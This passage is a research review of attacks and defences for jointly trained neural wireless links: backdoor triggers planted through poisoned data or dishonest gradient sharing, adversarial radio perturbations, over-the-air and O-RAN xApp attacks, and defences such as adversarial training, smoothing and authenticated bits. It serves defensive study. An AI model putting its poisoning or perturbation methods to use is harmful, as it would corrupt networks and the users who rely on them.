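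A contributor can do more when the training uses labels. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems*, consider a shared model that its operator retrains on data that users upload. The attacker uploads watermarked pictures of the digit 4, labelled as 1. Wei and colleagues measure how well a filter finds these images, but don't report how often the backdoor would succeed without it.

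Federated training gives still more people access to the training process. *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles that train encoders and decoders together by sending gradients to a regional control centre. A malicious vehicle can send noise to make the model worse, or choose gradients that make it misrepresent one category of data. Roadside stations then send the trained models to other vehicles, so one successful attack could affect many receivers.

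Wan and colleagues expect federated training to weaken their backdoor, because averaging dilutes each participant's contribution. With 100 equally weighted vehicles, one attacker supplies 1% of each update. The attacker could multiply the malicious gradient by 100, but a gradient that large would be easy to spot. Federated training therefore lets more participants attack but gives each one less influence. Which effect matters more depends on how many participants cooperate in an attack and how the control centre checks updates.

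Some systems also rely on a knowledge base, a store of facts or models that both ends use to interpret messages. *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* (2024) warns that attackers could insert false entries or make the two copies disagree, and notes that the second attack was still unexplored in this field. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) adds that such tampering could systematically bias the receiver's interpretation. These arguments are plausible given how the systems work, but none of the backdoor experiments above involves a knowledge base, and joint training doesn't require one.

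### What joint training changes

The experiments show that backdoors work in jointly trained classifiers and in learned links, and can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. The experiments don't measure whether training both ends together makes a system easier to poison. The case that it does is based on three arguments about how joint training works.

First, one poisoned dataset shapes both ends, which can matter a lot when the link is narrow. An encoder trained on clean data may discard the rotation because it doesn't help distinguish BPSK from QPSK, and a poisoned decoder would then have no trigger to respond to. An encoder trained on poisoned data learns that the rotation predicts the label, so it passes that information on or acts on it directly. A link trained to reproduce the signal accurately tends to deliver the trigger even if nobody has poisoned the link. Joint training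 may therefore block a trigger when the attacker can reach only the decoder's training, but help deliver it when the attacker can poison the shared data. Researchers could test this by poisoning one end at a time.

Joint training may also force two companies to cooperate. If one makes the sensor and another makes the base station, they have to share data, models or gradients. Suppose they share gradients. Since y = x + n, the encoder's gradient is

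∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂x/∂θ)

where L is the loss and θ stands for the encoder's parameters. The base station's maker computes the first factor and sends it to the sensor's maker, who computes the second. A dishonest base-station maker could work out the first factor from a false label whenever the trigger appears. The sensor's maker would see only a list of numbers, and couldn't check them without the labels and the decoder.

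This arrangement is a form of split learning, which *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) lists as a protection against backdoors inserted during training. It lets each company keep its own network private but requires each to trust the other's messages. None of the backdoor experiments above tests this kind of attack. The closest evidence is the evasion attack by Kang and colleagues, which exploited an interface that existed only because different parties trained the two ends.

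The third argument is that a joint system can be harder to repair. An operator who finds a backdoor in a separate classifier can replace the classifier and leave the link alone. In a joint system, the operator could freeze the encoder and train a new decoder on clean data, but this works only if the encoder still sends different symbols for rotated BPSK and QPSK. If it sends the same symbol for both, no decoder can tell them apart, and the operator has to replace the network in every sensor. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related problem in systems that keep learning after deployment, where poisoned updates can gradually change what the transmitted features mean while every bit still arrives correctly. Ordinary link monitoring wouldn't detect this, although regular tests on labelled examples might.

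## Defence experiments and design choices that change the balance

Replacing the neural network in every sensor is expensive, so an operator would rather build in protection from the start. Researchers have trained joint systems on attacked examples, added networks that clean up the received signal, filtered the training data, and sent learned features as ordinary encrypted bits. Most tested their defences against attackers who did not specifically try to get round them, so the true gains may be smaller than reported. The most dependable protection is message authentication, which is decades old but protects only the radio link.

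### Where to put adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the training goal to

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most harms the current network f, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that harm. The inner search usually uses PGD, which makes training several times slower but does not slow the finished network.

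Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures this loss for image classifiers with no radio link. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, adversarially trained models classified 27–64% of attacked images correctly and 82–94% of clean ones. Their clean accuracy was still substantially lower than that of ordinary models with the same architecture.

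The designer of a joint link must also choose where in the chain to add the training perturbations. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, tested three places in DeepSC, the joint system for text. DeepSC turns each word into 128 numbers (the embedding). A transformer encoder turns these into another 128, and a channel encoder compresses them to 16 for transmission. The attacker is malicious software inside the transmitter that can change each number by up to 0.3 at one of these points.

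The table gives results for European Parliament text at an SNR of 9 dB. BLEU measures how many of the received words match the original, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Place of attack | BLEU, undefended | Change with embedding defence | Change with encoder defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.00 | −0.086 | −0.26 |
| Embedding | 0.71 | +0.149 | −0.444 |
| Encoder output | 0.10 | +0.615 | +0.537 |

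Training at the encoder output improved performance against attacks there by 0.537, but reduced it against attacks on the embedding by 0.444. On British parliamentary text, the loss was larger, at 0.587. Training at the embedding did better in every comparison, including against attacks on the encoder output, and reduced performance on clean text by only a third as much. Training at both points kept most of the gain against encoder attacks and avoided much of the loss against embedding attacks. All these effects were smaller on a fading channel, where the gain fell from 0.537 to 0.155 and the loss from 0.444 to 0.066.

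A defence placed downstream may hurt because a network can withstand a fixed perturbation of 0.3 by making its signals larger. The earlier layers would then also amplify anything an attacker added to the embedding. Slim and colleagues leave testing such explanations to future work.

They also propose a way to predict the weakest point before anyone attacks:

s = ε · ‖∇L‖₁

The first-order estimate of how much FGSM would raise the loss was largest at the encoder output, where BLEU fell to 0.10 under attack. It was smaller at the embedding (BLEU 0.71) and smallest at the channel encoder (BLEU 0.96). The estimate therefore ranked the three points correctly by damage, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

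Part of the pattern comes from the number of values at each point. A block of 40 words has 5,120 values at the embedding and 640 at the channel encoder, so s would be eight times as large at the embedding if gradient entries had equal magnitude. An attack at the channel encoder is the closest of the three to an over-the-air attack. The transmitter scales its output to an average power of 1 per value, so a change of 0.3 is about −10.5 dB relative to the signal if the attack comes after scaling. That change lowered BLEU by only about 0.04, which leaves adversarial training little to fix there.

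The attacker knows the network's weights, so the attack takes the defence into account. But the PGD attack uses a step size of 1 with a perturbation limit of 0.3, so each step pushes every number to one end of its range, regardless of the earlier steps. Smaller steps might find a more damaging perturbation.

### When the defence destroys the classifier

Slim and colleagues then replaced the text decoder with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, and retrained the whole system. The defences did badly in this setup, which is much closer to task-oriented communication. Three of the four defended versions gave the same answer to every review. On film reviews (the SST2 dataset) with Gaussian noise, those three had an accuracy of 49–50%, compared with 83.4% without a defence.

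Training on both clean and attacked examples can favour a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, because no attack can change that answer. If the classifier always gives both labels a probability of one half, its cross-entropy is 0.69 with or without an attack. When clean and attacked examples have equal weight, a working classifier with a clean loss of 0.40 does better only if its average loss under attack stays below about 0.99. A single confident mistake, with a probability of 0.1 on the correct label, has a loss of 2.3.

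This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks at the encoder output barely hurt the undefended classifier, yet training against them also led the classifier to give the same answer for every input. Perhaps those attacks do more harm early in training, before the two classes are well separated. Slim and colleagues expect that a limit of 0.1 or a task with at least four labels would avoid the collapse, but they haven't tested either.

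The version trained at the channel encoder still worked, with 83.8% accuracy. But under an attack on the embedding, it did worse than the undefended classifier, by 5 to 11 points on film reviews and about 31 on Yelp reviews. So none of the four defences produced a working classifier that better resisted attacks at the system's weakest point.

An older variant replaces PGD with a second neural network. In *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, Dong, Wang and Yao (2021) trained a generator to produce harmful perturbations from the transmitted signal while the decoder learned to resist them. Against white-box attacks, the trained system was about as robust as one with ordinary adversarial training, without the extra errors on clean signals. It also beat BPSK with a Hamming code, but the Hamming receiver rounded each bit before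 decoding, which loses nearly 2 dB at low error rates compared with choosing the nearest codeword, as Sadeghi and Larsson's receiver did. Dong and colleagues also attacked the Hamming link with a perturbation computed for a neural decoder, which was the main flaw of the 2019 comparison too.

### Cleaning up the received signal

Adversarial training on altered images gives little protection if the attacker moves to the radio channel, as the experiments in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* confirm. That system tries to cover both places without using more bandwidth:

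- two encoders process the image, and each gets half of the available channel uses;
- a small network at each encoder drops the features that it expects an attacker to exploit, having learned from gradients during training;
- the receiver combines the two signals, with less weight on the one that seems less reliable, and estimates how badly they have suffered;
- a diffusion model adds noise to the combined features and then removes it, starting from more noise when the estimated damage is greater.

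Under a 20-step PGD attack, the defence was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than the best competing defence with the same number of channel uses. On a fading channel, under an optimised radio attack 10 dB weaker than the signal, its image quality was up to 10.8 dB better than a competitor's. Removing any of its main parts lowered accuracy under attack.

Several parts of the design can hide gradients from an attacker. The system makes discrete choices about which features to keep and how many diffusion steps to run. The diffusion model also starts from random noise, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The defence still did best against an attack that uses only the system's output scores, which is some reassurance, though random noise disturbs those scores too. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* leaves attacks on the system's individual parts to future work.

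One such attack follows from the way the receiver estimates damage. Its main clue is the disagreement between the two received signals r₁ and r₂:

ρ = ‖r₁ − r₂‖² / (‖r₁‖² + ‖r₂‖²)

An attacker who shifts both signals by the same amount leaves the numerator unchanged, so the receiver may measure little disagreement and clean up less than it should. The attacker would need to know both channels to do this over the air, but could instead perturb the image, which passes through both encoders, and search for a perturbation that shifts their outputs together.

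This defence requires extra computation because the transmitter runs two encoders and the receiver runs the diffusion network several times per image, with more runs when it estimates more damage. An attacker could exploit this to slow the receiver down. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* lists attacks that overload the receiver's processing among the threats to these systems.

### Finding a backdoor

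None of this helps if the attacker has poisoned the training data, so defenders also inspect the data and the finished model. Wei and colleagues compare training examples by semantic similarity and flag those that cross a threshold. Making the threshold stricter catches more poisoned examples but also discards more good data.

For the spectrum sensor, a much simpler filter should work. The attacker's rotation doesn't change the length of BPSK's average squared snapshot, so the operator could discard every recording labelled QPSK for which this length exceeds 0.7. Even at an SNR of 0 dB, this would catch over 90% of the relabelled BPSK recordings and lose about 1% of the genuine QPSK. The filter uses a physical difference between the signals that a false label can't change, but there is no such simple test for photographs.

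Inspecting the model is harder. One method finds, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every input. A backdoor shows up as a label that needs an unusually small change, but with only two labels, BPSK and QPSK, there is little basis for judging what is unusual. Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, because they may serve the backdoor, but the spectrum sensor's decoder has only 40 neurons in its hidden layers and may need them all. If different companies own the two ends, neither can inspect the whole system.

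Another defence is to include triggers with correct labels in the training data. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* describes a scheme called Poison Immunity, which creates poisoned examples during training so that the model learns to recognise them, but which slows training. In 2026, Sagduyu and colleagues tested a similar defence against their backdoor for two transmitters, adding trigger waveforms to the received signal during training but keeping the true labels. The attack's success rate fell to around chance, and accuracy on ordinary signals rose by 0.32%.

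The result is surprisingly good, given that Sagduyu and colleagues say they generated the defender's triggers independently of the attacker's. Two independent random waveforms of 100 complex numbers typically share only about 1% of their power, so a receiver could learn to respond to the attacker's waveform and not to others. However, their equations for the attack and the defence use the same symbol for the trigger. If the waveform was the same, the defender knew the trigger in advance, and the experiment gives little evidence about how the defence handles an unknown one. Either way, the attacker did not switch to a different kind of waveform in response to the defence.

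### Starving the trigger

In 2022 Sagduyu and colleagues suggested a defence that needs no new network. The transmitter could lower its power, or use fewer symbols, to the point where digits remain recognisable but the small plus sign gets lost. This would also save energy.

But it reduces the link's margin against interference. Suppose the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and a jammer has as much power as the noise. The signal is then five times as strong as the noise and jamming combined, a ratio of 7 dB. If the transmitter cuts its power to a quarter, this ratio falls to 1.25, or 1 dB. A crafted perturbation at −10 dB relative to the signal rises to −4 dB, even though the attacker's power hasn't changed. Using fewer symbols has a similar effect, because the attacker has less total signal energy to overcome.

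The defence also fails when the encoder detects the trigger before transmission, as it can in the spectrum sensor. Lowering the power could even activate a backdoor that responds to a noisy channel.

Yang and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding the noise to the image instead. Their defence, semantic smoothing, gives every pixel random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the received results:

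S(x) = E[f(x + noise)]

where f is the whole link. Success rates for their SemBugger attack fell from over 99.9% to below 1% at an SNR of 25 dB, while image quality dropped by less than 0.5 dB.

These figures are hard to reconcile with such strong noise. On ImageNet, the PSNR of one link fell from 37.23 to 36.82 dB, an extra squared error of about 0.00002 per pixel value. The added noise has a squared error of 0.0625. If the link passed the noise on unchanged, the receiver would have to average more than 3,000 noisy copies to reduce the error that far, or about 800 if compression removed three quarters of the noise. Each copy would have to cross the radio channel, yet the reported processing time averages 1.5 milliseconds per image. Perhaps the noise was weaker than stated, or the links removed far more than three quarters of it.

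The defence does come with a guarantee, which holds however cleverly the attacker trains the backdoor. A trigger fails if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) is at most

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the chance that a noisy copy of the clean image gets through without producing the attacker's picture, and Φ⁻¹ turns this chance into a number of standard deviations. If p is 99.9%, R is 0.77. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of about 3.5/255 to every value. The white plus sign from the MNIST attack has a length of 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Covering it at this noise level would take a failure rate below one in 10³².

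Beyond that radius, the only support for the defence comes from experiments in which the attacker didn't adapt. Someone who controls training could still teach the system to recognise the trigger by adding the same noise to the poisoned images. Yang and colleagues warn that defences without a guarantee tend to fail against attackers who adapt.

### Learned features over an authenticated link

A designer can also train the encoder and classifier together but send the features as bits over a conventional link. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* describes the main versions. The simplest rounds each feature to one of a fixed set of values. Another matches each group of features to an entry in a shared codebook and sends the entry's number. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the rounding.

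Once the features are bits, standard authenticated encryption applies. The transmitter encrypts them with a secret key and attaches a tag, a short string that depends on the key and on every bit of the message. It then adds error-correction coding to protect the result during transmission. The receiver corrects errors, recomputes the tag and discards the message if the recomputed tag doesn't match the received one. With a 64-bit tag, a forged message passes about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. A counter in each message stops an attacker from replaying an old one, such as yesterday's report that no radar was present.

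With error correction, an attacker on the radio channel can no longer steer the decision, because small perturbations are removed and larger ones make the message fail. This removes the differentiable path from the received signal to the label. It also stops triggers added to the received signal during use. Authenticating the messages exchanged in training would keep outsiders from forging them, but would not stop a dishonest participant.

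A system that sends bits can still be jointly trained for the task. This weakens the claim that joint training itself exposes the radio signal to attack, because the exposure comes from letting a neural network interpret the raw signal.

Several entry points stay open:

- An attacker at the sensor can alter the input before encryption, and the link will faithfully deliver and authenticate the wrong features.
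- Poisoned training data works as before, as does a backdoor in a network from an outside supplier.
- A strong jammer can still stop messages from arriving, although the receiver at least knows that they are missing.

Rounding adds its own weakness, because a tiny perturbation at the sensor can move a feature across a rounding boundary and change what the transmitter sends. With a codebook, the same perturbation can select an entry with quite a different meaning. An attacker who tampers with one copy of the codebook can change the meaning of every message. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues conclude that encryption and authentication are necessary but not sufficient, since attackers can change the outcome without disturbing any packets.

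The hybrid loses some of the efficiency that made joint designs attractive. At eight bits each, the spectrum sensor's two numbers take 16 bits, and a 64-bit tag and 32-bit counter bring the message to 112 bits. With QPSK and a code that doubles the number of bits, sending the message takes 112 channel uses instead of one. Sending 100 recordings under one tag cuts this to about 17 per recording, but the base station has to wait for the batch. If the sensor classified the recordings itself, a batch of 100 labels would need only about 2 per recording.

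The tag adds proportionally less to larger messages. Hu and colleagues tested a system with stored vectors that sends 784 bits per image, so even a 128-bit tag would add only 16%. The hybrid's greater drawback may be lower accuracy on a poor channel, because it brings back the cliff effect. In the retrieval study by Jankowski and colleagues, the separated system that performed worse than the joint one was essentially a hybrid without encryption.

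Encryption is poorly suited to a link that sends features directly as analog symbols, because the receiver gets slightly wrong numbers and ordinary decryption turns these small errors into unusable output. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantic-Enabled 6G Communication*, recommend methods that tolerate errors, such as shuffling the features in a secret order. Like the secret rotation proposed by Sarwate and Gastpar, shuffling should scatter an attacker's perturbation when the receiver restores the order, but it doesn't detect tampering. *Secure Semantic Communication With Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a system that encrypts the data first and then extracts features from the encrypted data. This requires a cipher that leaves some structure for the encoder to use.

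### Eavesdropping

Sending only what the task needs gives an eavesdropper less data to intercept, but that data may be the sensitive part. *Physical Layer Security for Digital Semantic Communication* (2026) warns that even a few leaked bits can reveal a lot about the source. It proposes learning how much protection each bit needs and allocating transmit power and deliberate noise accordingly.

In a model inversion attack, the eavesdropper trains a network to rebuild the original image from intercepted features. Guo and colleagues tested four protections against such an attacker, who could also query the encoder:

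- random noise on the features;
- a secret shuffle;
- training the encoder against a simulated eavesdropper;
- a learned codebook.

On CIFAR-10, the shuffle leaked the least information but reduced accuracy. The codebook and the simulated eavesdropper gave the best balance between leakage and accuracy at SNRs of 8 dB and above. Below 8 dB, the codebook system lost accuracy because noise corrupted the codebook entry numbers.

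In a test on faces, the codebook system recognised smiles with 79.9% accuracy and the shuffled system with 67.2%. The codebook system had 12.6 million parameters, compared with the shuffled system's 3.2 million, and took over four times as long to train, which may explain some of the gap. The shuffling can't explain it, because the receiver reverses the shuffle exactly.

The attacker trained separately against each system, which is a fairer test than most defences here received. But shuffling the features protects them only if the order keeps changing. The first layer of a network can learn any fixed order, so a fixed shuffle would barely hinder an eavesdropper who trains on shuffled features. If the features are sent as bits, ordinary encryption prevents eavesdropping over the air without any change to the networks.

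### The choices side by side

| Design choice | Accuracy without an attack | Evasion | Backdoors | Other costs | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at the embedding | Small loss on text; classifier collapsed | Helped text at two of three points | Not tested | Slower training | Partly; knew the weights but took coarse steps |
| Adversarial training at the encoder output | Larger loss on text; classifier collapsed | Helped there, hurt at the embedding | Not tested | Slower training | Partly, as above |
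| Two encoders with diffusion clean-up | Cost unclear | Helped against image and radio attacks | Not tested | Second encoder, repeated diffusion runs | Not to the individual parts |
| Filtering training data | Loses some good examples | No direct effect | Helps if poisoned data stands out | Needs a reliable test for poison | No |
| Training with correctly labelled triggers | Slight gain | Not tested | Success fell to about chance | Extra training | No |
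| Noise on the input | Under 0.5 dB of image quality | Not tested | Success fell below 1%; guarantee for small triggers | Extra transmissions if the receiver averages copies | No, but the guarantee covers it |
| Less power or fewer symbols | Small loss if chosen carefully | Makes radio attacks easier | Helps only if the trigger must cross the link | None; saves energy | No |
| Features as authenticated bits | Abrupt failure on poor channels | Stops tampering in transit, not at the sensor | Stops triggers added on the air during use | Tags, keys and error correction | Protection doesn't depend on the attacker's method |

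## Evidence from radio hardware, standards and deployment

Almost all attack experiments on learned links and joint systems are simulations in which the perturbation reaches the receiver with the right timing, phase and strength. A real attacker has to achieve this from a separate radio. Hardware tests can show whether that is feasible, and standards documents can show which company would train and hold each network. Neither compares joint with separated designs, and nobody seems to have published a hardware attack on a jointly trained link and classifier.

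### Attacks over the air

The closest test is the one by Chang and colleagues, who attacked learned links followed by separate classifiers. Two software-defined radios exchanged the data at 2.4 GHz, and a third transmitted the perturbation from behind a wall. The attacker had no synchronisation with either radio and didn't know the state of the channel between them. Most of what the attacker did know is easy to find out:

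- the carrier frequency;
- the general type of neural network, and the fact that the link spreads its symbols over many frequencies at once (OFDM);
- the coding rates that the system might use;
- the statistics of the attacker's own channel to the receiver, which an attacker can estimate by listening to the receiver's regular Wi-Fi beacons.

The attack succeeded 81.6% of the time on average against classifiers of video and sound. Chang and colleagues report that this is only 8.7% below the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. This gap measures how much less often the attack succeeds without that knowledge. It doesn't measure how much of a simulated attack's success carries over to real radios.

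The perturbation had between 1% and 10% of the signal's power. Overshadowing attacks on conventional cellular links, cited by Chang and colleagues, need roughly 46% to 200% of the genuine signal's power (−3.4 to +3 dB). The two attacks have different goals, so this gap doesn't by itself show that learned links are much easier to attack. Overshadowing makes the receiver accept a message the attacker chose, while the perturbation mostly corrupts the data or its label.

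Chang and colleagues encrypted images with a scheme suited to links that don't transmit bits, but the attack still lowered the PSNR by up to 5.88 dB. The scheme hides the content from an eavesdropper but has no tag that would let the receiver detect tampering.

Eavesdropping is even easier, because a listener needs no timing or transmit power. *DeepGuard* tested it on DeepJSCC with three radios and more than 40 hours of transmissions. The eavesdropper was closer to the transmitter than the receiver was in some tests, and in a worse position than the receiver in others.

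An earlier radio attack by Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, also dealt with missing synchronisation and channel effects. However, Chang and colleagues point out that it targets preambles, the publicly known signals at the start of a transmission. It doesn't extend to a learned link's data symbols, which the attacker can't predict.

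### When the attacker owns the transmitter

Only one of these experiments directly measures how accuracy changes between simulation and over-the-air transmission. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a classifier that identifies types of radio signal. One radio broadcast signals with and without adversarial perturbations, and another received them 4 to 16 feet away. Moving from simulation to 4 feet lowered accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and by 3.7% on perturbed ones. Going from 4 to 16 feet changed accuracy by less than 1% on both, although the signal weakened by 11.8 dB. Ordinary noise, added as a control, only slightly lowered accuracy.

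The attack lost almost none of its effectiveness, but this was an easy case. The perturbation and the signal came from the same antenna, so they arrived and faded together, and their power ratio stayed the same at any distance.

In *Hacking the Waveform* (2020), the attacker also alters its own transmission. The victim is a classifier that recognises individual radios by tiny flaws in their hardware. Without knowing the classifier's parameters, the attacker passes its signal through a short trained filter to imitate another radio. On a testbed with 64 ceiling antennas and five nominally identical radios, the attack fooled the classifier 79% of the time, and 97% with a longer filter and a looser limit on distortion. Replaying a recording worked 30% of the time.

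Transmitter hardware can also supply a backdoor trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) uses the distortion that a power amplifier adds to a signal, and the attack withstood several defences.

This matters for the spectrum sensor because an attacker who wants BPSK to pass for QPSK may well own the BPSK transmitter, and would then need no synchronisation. But the attack enters through the sensor's input, which every design has, jointly trained or not.

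An attacker has to detect a signal before disturbing it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) models this by starting the perturbation only after synchronisation and a further delay of up to 1 millisecond. The delay weakens the attack because the beginning of the signal is not perturbed. With more power, the attacker can nearly match the effect of perturbing the whole signal.

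### How far these results carry over to joint systems

A joint system that sends hundreds of symbols per image probably shares the weakness that Chang and colleagues exploited, since it also feeds the received signal to a neural network. A joint system that sends very little, such as the spectrum sensor, would finish transmitting long before a reactive attacker began, so the attacker would have to transmit continuously or know the sensor's schedule. The sensor needs only one channel use, whereas a Wi-Fi transmitter can send 250 OFDM symbols in 1 millisecond, each with dozens of channel uses.

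Phase is a greater obstacle. A perturbation spread over many symbols keeps its pattern when the channel rotates every symbol by the same angle, and an attacker can train a pattern that works at any angle. A perturbation of one symbol has no such pattern, so an attacker who can't control its phase pushes the symbol in a random direction, as a jammer would. If the sensor sends +1 for one label and −1 for the other, a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal moves the symbol by 0.32 even with perfect phase, about a third of the way to the midpoint. The success rates on hardware are therefore weak evidence about a system this small.

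### Neural receivers with a standard code

Manufacturers are likely to deploy partly neural receivers before fully joint systems. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) simulated two such 5G receivers in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*. In both, a neural network estimates the channel and the coded bits, and a standard LDPC decoder then corrects errors.

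Saini and colleagues found that, at low and moderate power, an attack that followed the gradient through the whole receiver did hardly more damage than noise of the same power. When they instead targeted the bit estimates before the LDPC decoder, the share of blocks with errors rose by a factor of 10 to 10,000, so the receiver wasn't robust. They attribute the first attack's weakness to a function in the decoder that flattens out when the decoder is confident. Their cross-entropy loss may also have contributed, since its gradient for each bit equals the probability given to the wrong value, which is tiny when the decoder is confident.

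This is a warning for anyone who tests a hybrid design with an off-the-shelf attack, but it isn't evidence that a practical attack exists. The strongest attacker in the study knows the network and the channel, has perfect synchronisation, and adds the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas. Saini and colleagues say they show a vulnerability of the receiver model, not a practical over-the-air attack.

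### Control applications in open networks

An operator of an open radio access network (O-RAN) can combine equipment and software from different suppliers, including the xApps that run on the network's controller. Several groups have attacked an xApp that detects interference, and none needed to transmit a perturbation by radio.

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), Sapavath, Kim and colleagues altered data in a database that the controller's applications share. Small changes significantly lowered the classifier's accuracy on a laboratory network. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), the attacker is a malicious xApp with access to the same database and detailed knowledge of the victim's model. The xApp uses FGSM and PGD to make a jammed signal look like a normal one.

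Gajjar et al. (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, made the attack work without knowledge of the model and tested it on an LTE/5G testbed. According to Khoja's (2026) slides on this work, the xApp misses the interference, so the base station keeps a fixed modulation and coding scheme instead of adapting, and users get more errors and lower throughput. A single precomputed perturbation worked better than FGSM, which was slow enough that the xApp sometimes produced the correct output before the attack took effect. Adversarial training and defensive distillation forced the attacker to use a larger perturbation but didn't stop the attack.

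These attacks require write access to the data. They are therefore practical for a dishonest supplier but not for an outsider with only an antenna, and strict control over who may change the database would block them. The xApp is a separate classifier, so these experiments show that a network can have this weakness even if its links are not jointly trained.

### What 3GPP is standardising

3GPP, the organisation that writes the cellular standards, is developing a design that resembles joint training. It handles channel feedback, the report a phone sends to help a base station aim its beams. With hundreds of antenna ports the report becomes very large, and Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* describes it as a major bottleneck. A neural encoder on the phone compresses the report, and a matching decoder at the base station restores it. 3GPP studied the idea in Releases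 18 and 19 of its standards and approved it for specification in Release 20, according to *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025).

Unlike a jointly trained classifier, this design has a decoder that reproduces measurements, so a successful attack would misdirect a beam or slow a connection rather than change a label. The phone also sends bits rather than analog symbols. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), a record of proposals for a February meeting, includes a configuration with 64 numbers at two bits each, or 128 bits. These travel as control information over the conventional link, so the neural decoder's input does not vary smoothly with the radio signal. The simulated channel feedback that withstood 16 times as much attack power used analog symbols, so that result doesn't apply to this system.

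Semantic communication is at a much earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues, who ran that simulation, say that 3GPP's first 6G technical report, TR 22.870, includes two use cases for it. A use case describes a service that future networks might support, and doesn't commit 3GPP to neural transmitters, let alone to training them together with a classifier. Chang and colleagues cite a field trial of joint source-channel coding over 4G equipment.

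### Who could poison a matched pair

One company usually makes the phone and another the base station, and neither wants to share its model. The February summary lists three ways for them to make their networks compatible. The last column of the table is an inference from who supplies what.

| Arrangement | What passes between companies | Who could plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP specifies a complete reference model | Nothing beyond the published standard | Each company in its own network; anyone who corrupted the reference would affect everybody |
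| 3GPP specifies the encoder's structure, and companies exchange its parameters | Trained weights, from the network side to the device side | The network side, in the phone's encoder |
| 3GPP specifies a data format, and companies exchange datasets | Training data, from the network side to the device side | The network side, through the data |

A published reference model is the safest of these against a dishonest partner, because every company can inspect it and train its own half against it. Exchanged weights are the hardest to check, because the version under discussion doesn't include the measurements that the network side wants the decoder to reproduce. A phone maker would have to test the encoder on its own measurements and might never come across the trigger. A dataset lets the phone maker control training and try to filter out suspicious examples.

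The companies also disagree about the codebook that turns the encoder's numbers into bits. Vivo wants the network side to send one with each dataset or set of parameters, while Spreadtrum and MediaTek prefer codebooks fixed by 3GPP. The choice affects security as well as performance, because a codebook fixed in the standard leaves a partner one fewer component to tamper with.

Hardware tests suggest that the reference-model approach can work. Electronics360 (2025) reported that in February 2025 the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz and the chipmaker Qualcomm connected a neural encoder on a phone-sized device to a neural decoder in a network tester. Each company trained its own half, and reference models kept the two compatible. Temcom reports 51% higher throughput than with an older and fairly simple feedback format from Release 15. Two halves can therefore work together without being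 trained as a single network, which weakens the argument that matched networks require companies to trust each other's gradients.

Once the networks are in service, both ends have to switch models together. 3GPP plans to give each matched pair an identifier, but Korea Testing Laboratory observes, in testing proposals that 3GPP collected, that identifiers don't show when a new model takes effect. An operator investigating a sudden fault might then struggle to tell which model caused it. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), a review of 3GPP's work, also lists monitoring models efficiently and detecting changed conditions among the open problems.

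### Security documents and real incidents

Standards bodies and governments have recognised poisoning as a risk for several years. A November draft of 3GPP's *TR 33.877* (2022) lists user privacy and robustness against data poisoning among its key issues for AI in radio networks. The *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), from a working group of the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, lists "AI/ML poisoning" as an open challenge. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), a presentation from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers poisoned data and parameters, backdoors and evasion, and recommends starting with traditional security controls.

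The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry group behind the open specifications, has gone further and written security requirements. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) describes work during 2024 on protecting AI and machine learning under a zero-trust approach, in which no component gets access merely because it is inside the network. This approach suits the threat of a malicious xApp that edits a shared database. Two other standards bodies, ETSI and ATIS, published the alliance's four main security documents in 2025 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). These concerns apply to AI anywhere in the network, not specifically to joint training.

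The attacks on neural networks described above all took place in simulations or laboratories. The closest real-world parallel is a rise in successful attacks on telecoms by insiders working for nation states, which the O-RAN ALLIANCE says occurred in 2024. The alliance doesn't connect those attacks with manipulated models, but an insider has the access that poisoning requires. It is unknown whether anyone has attacked a neural link in service. Such links are rare, and an operator who saw one fail might blame ordinary interference.
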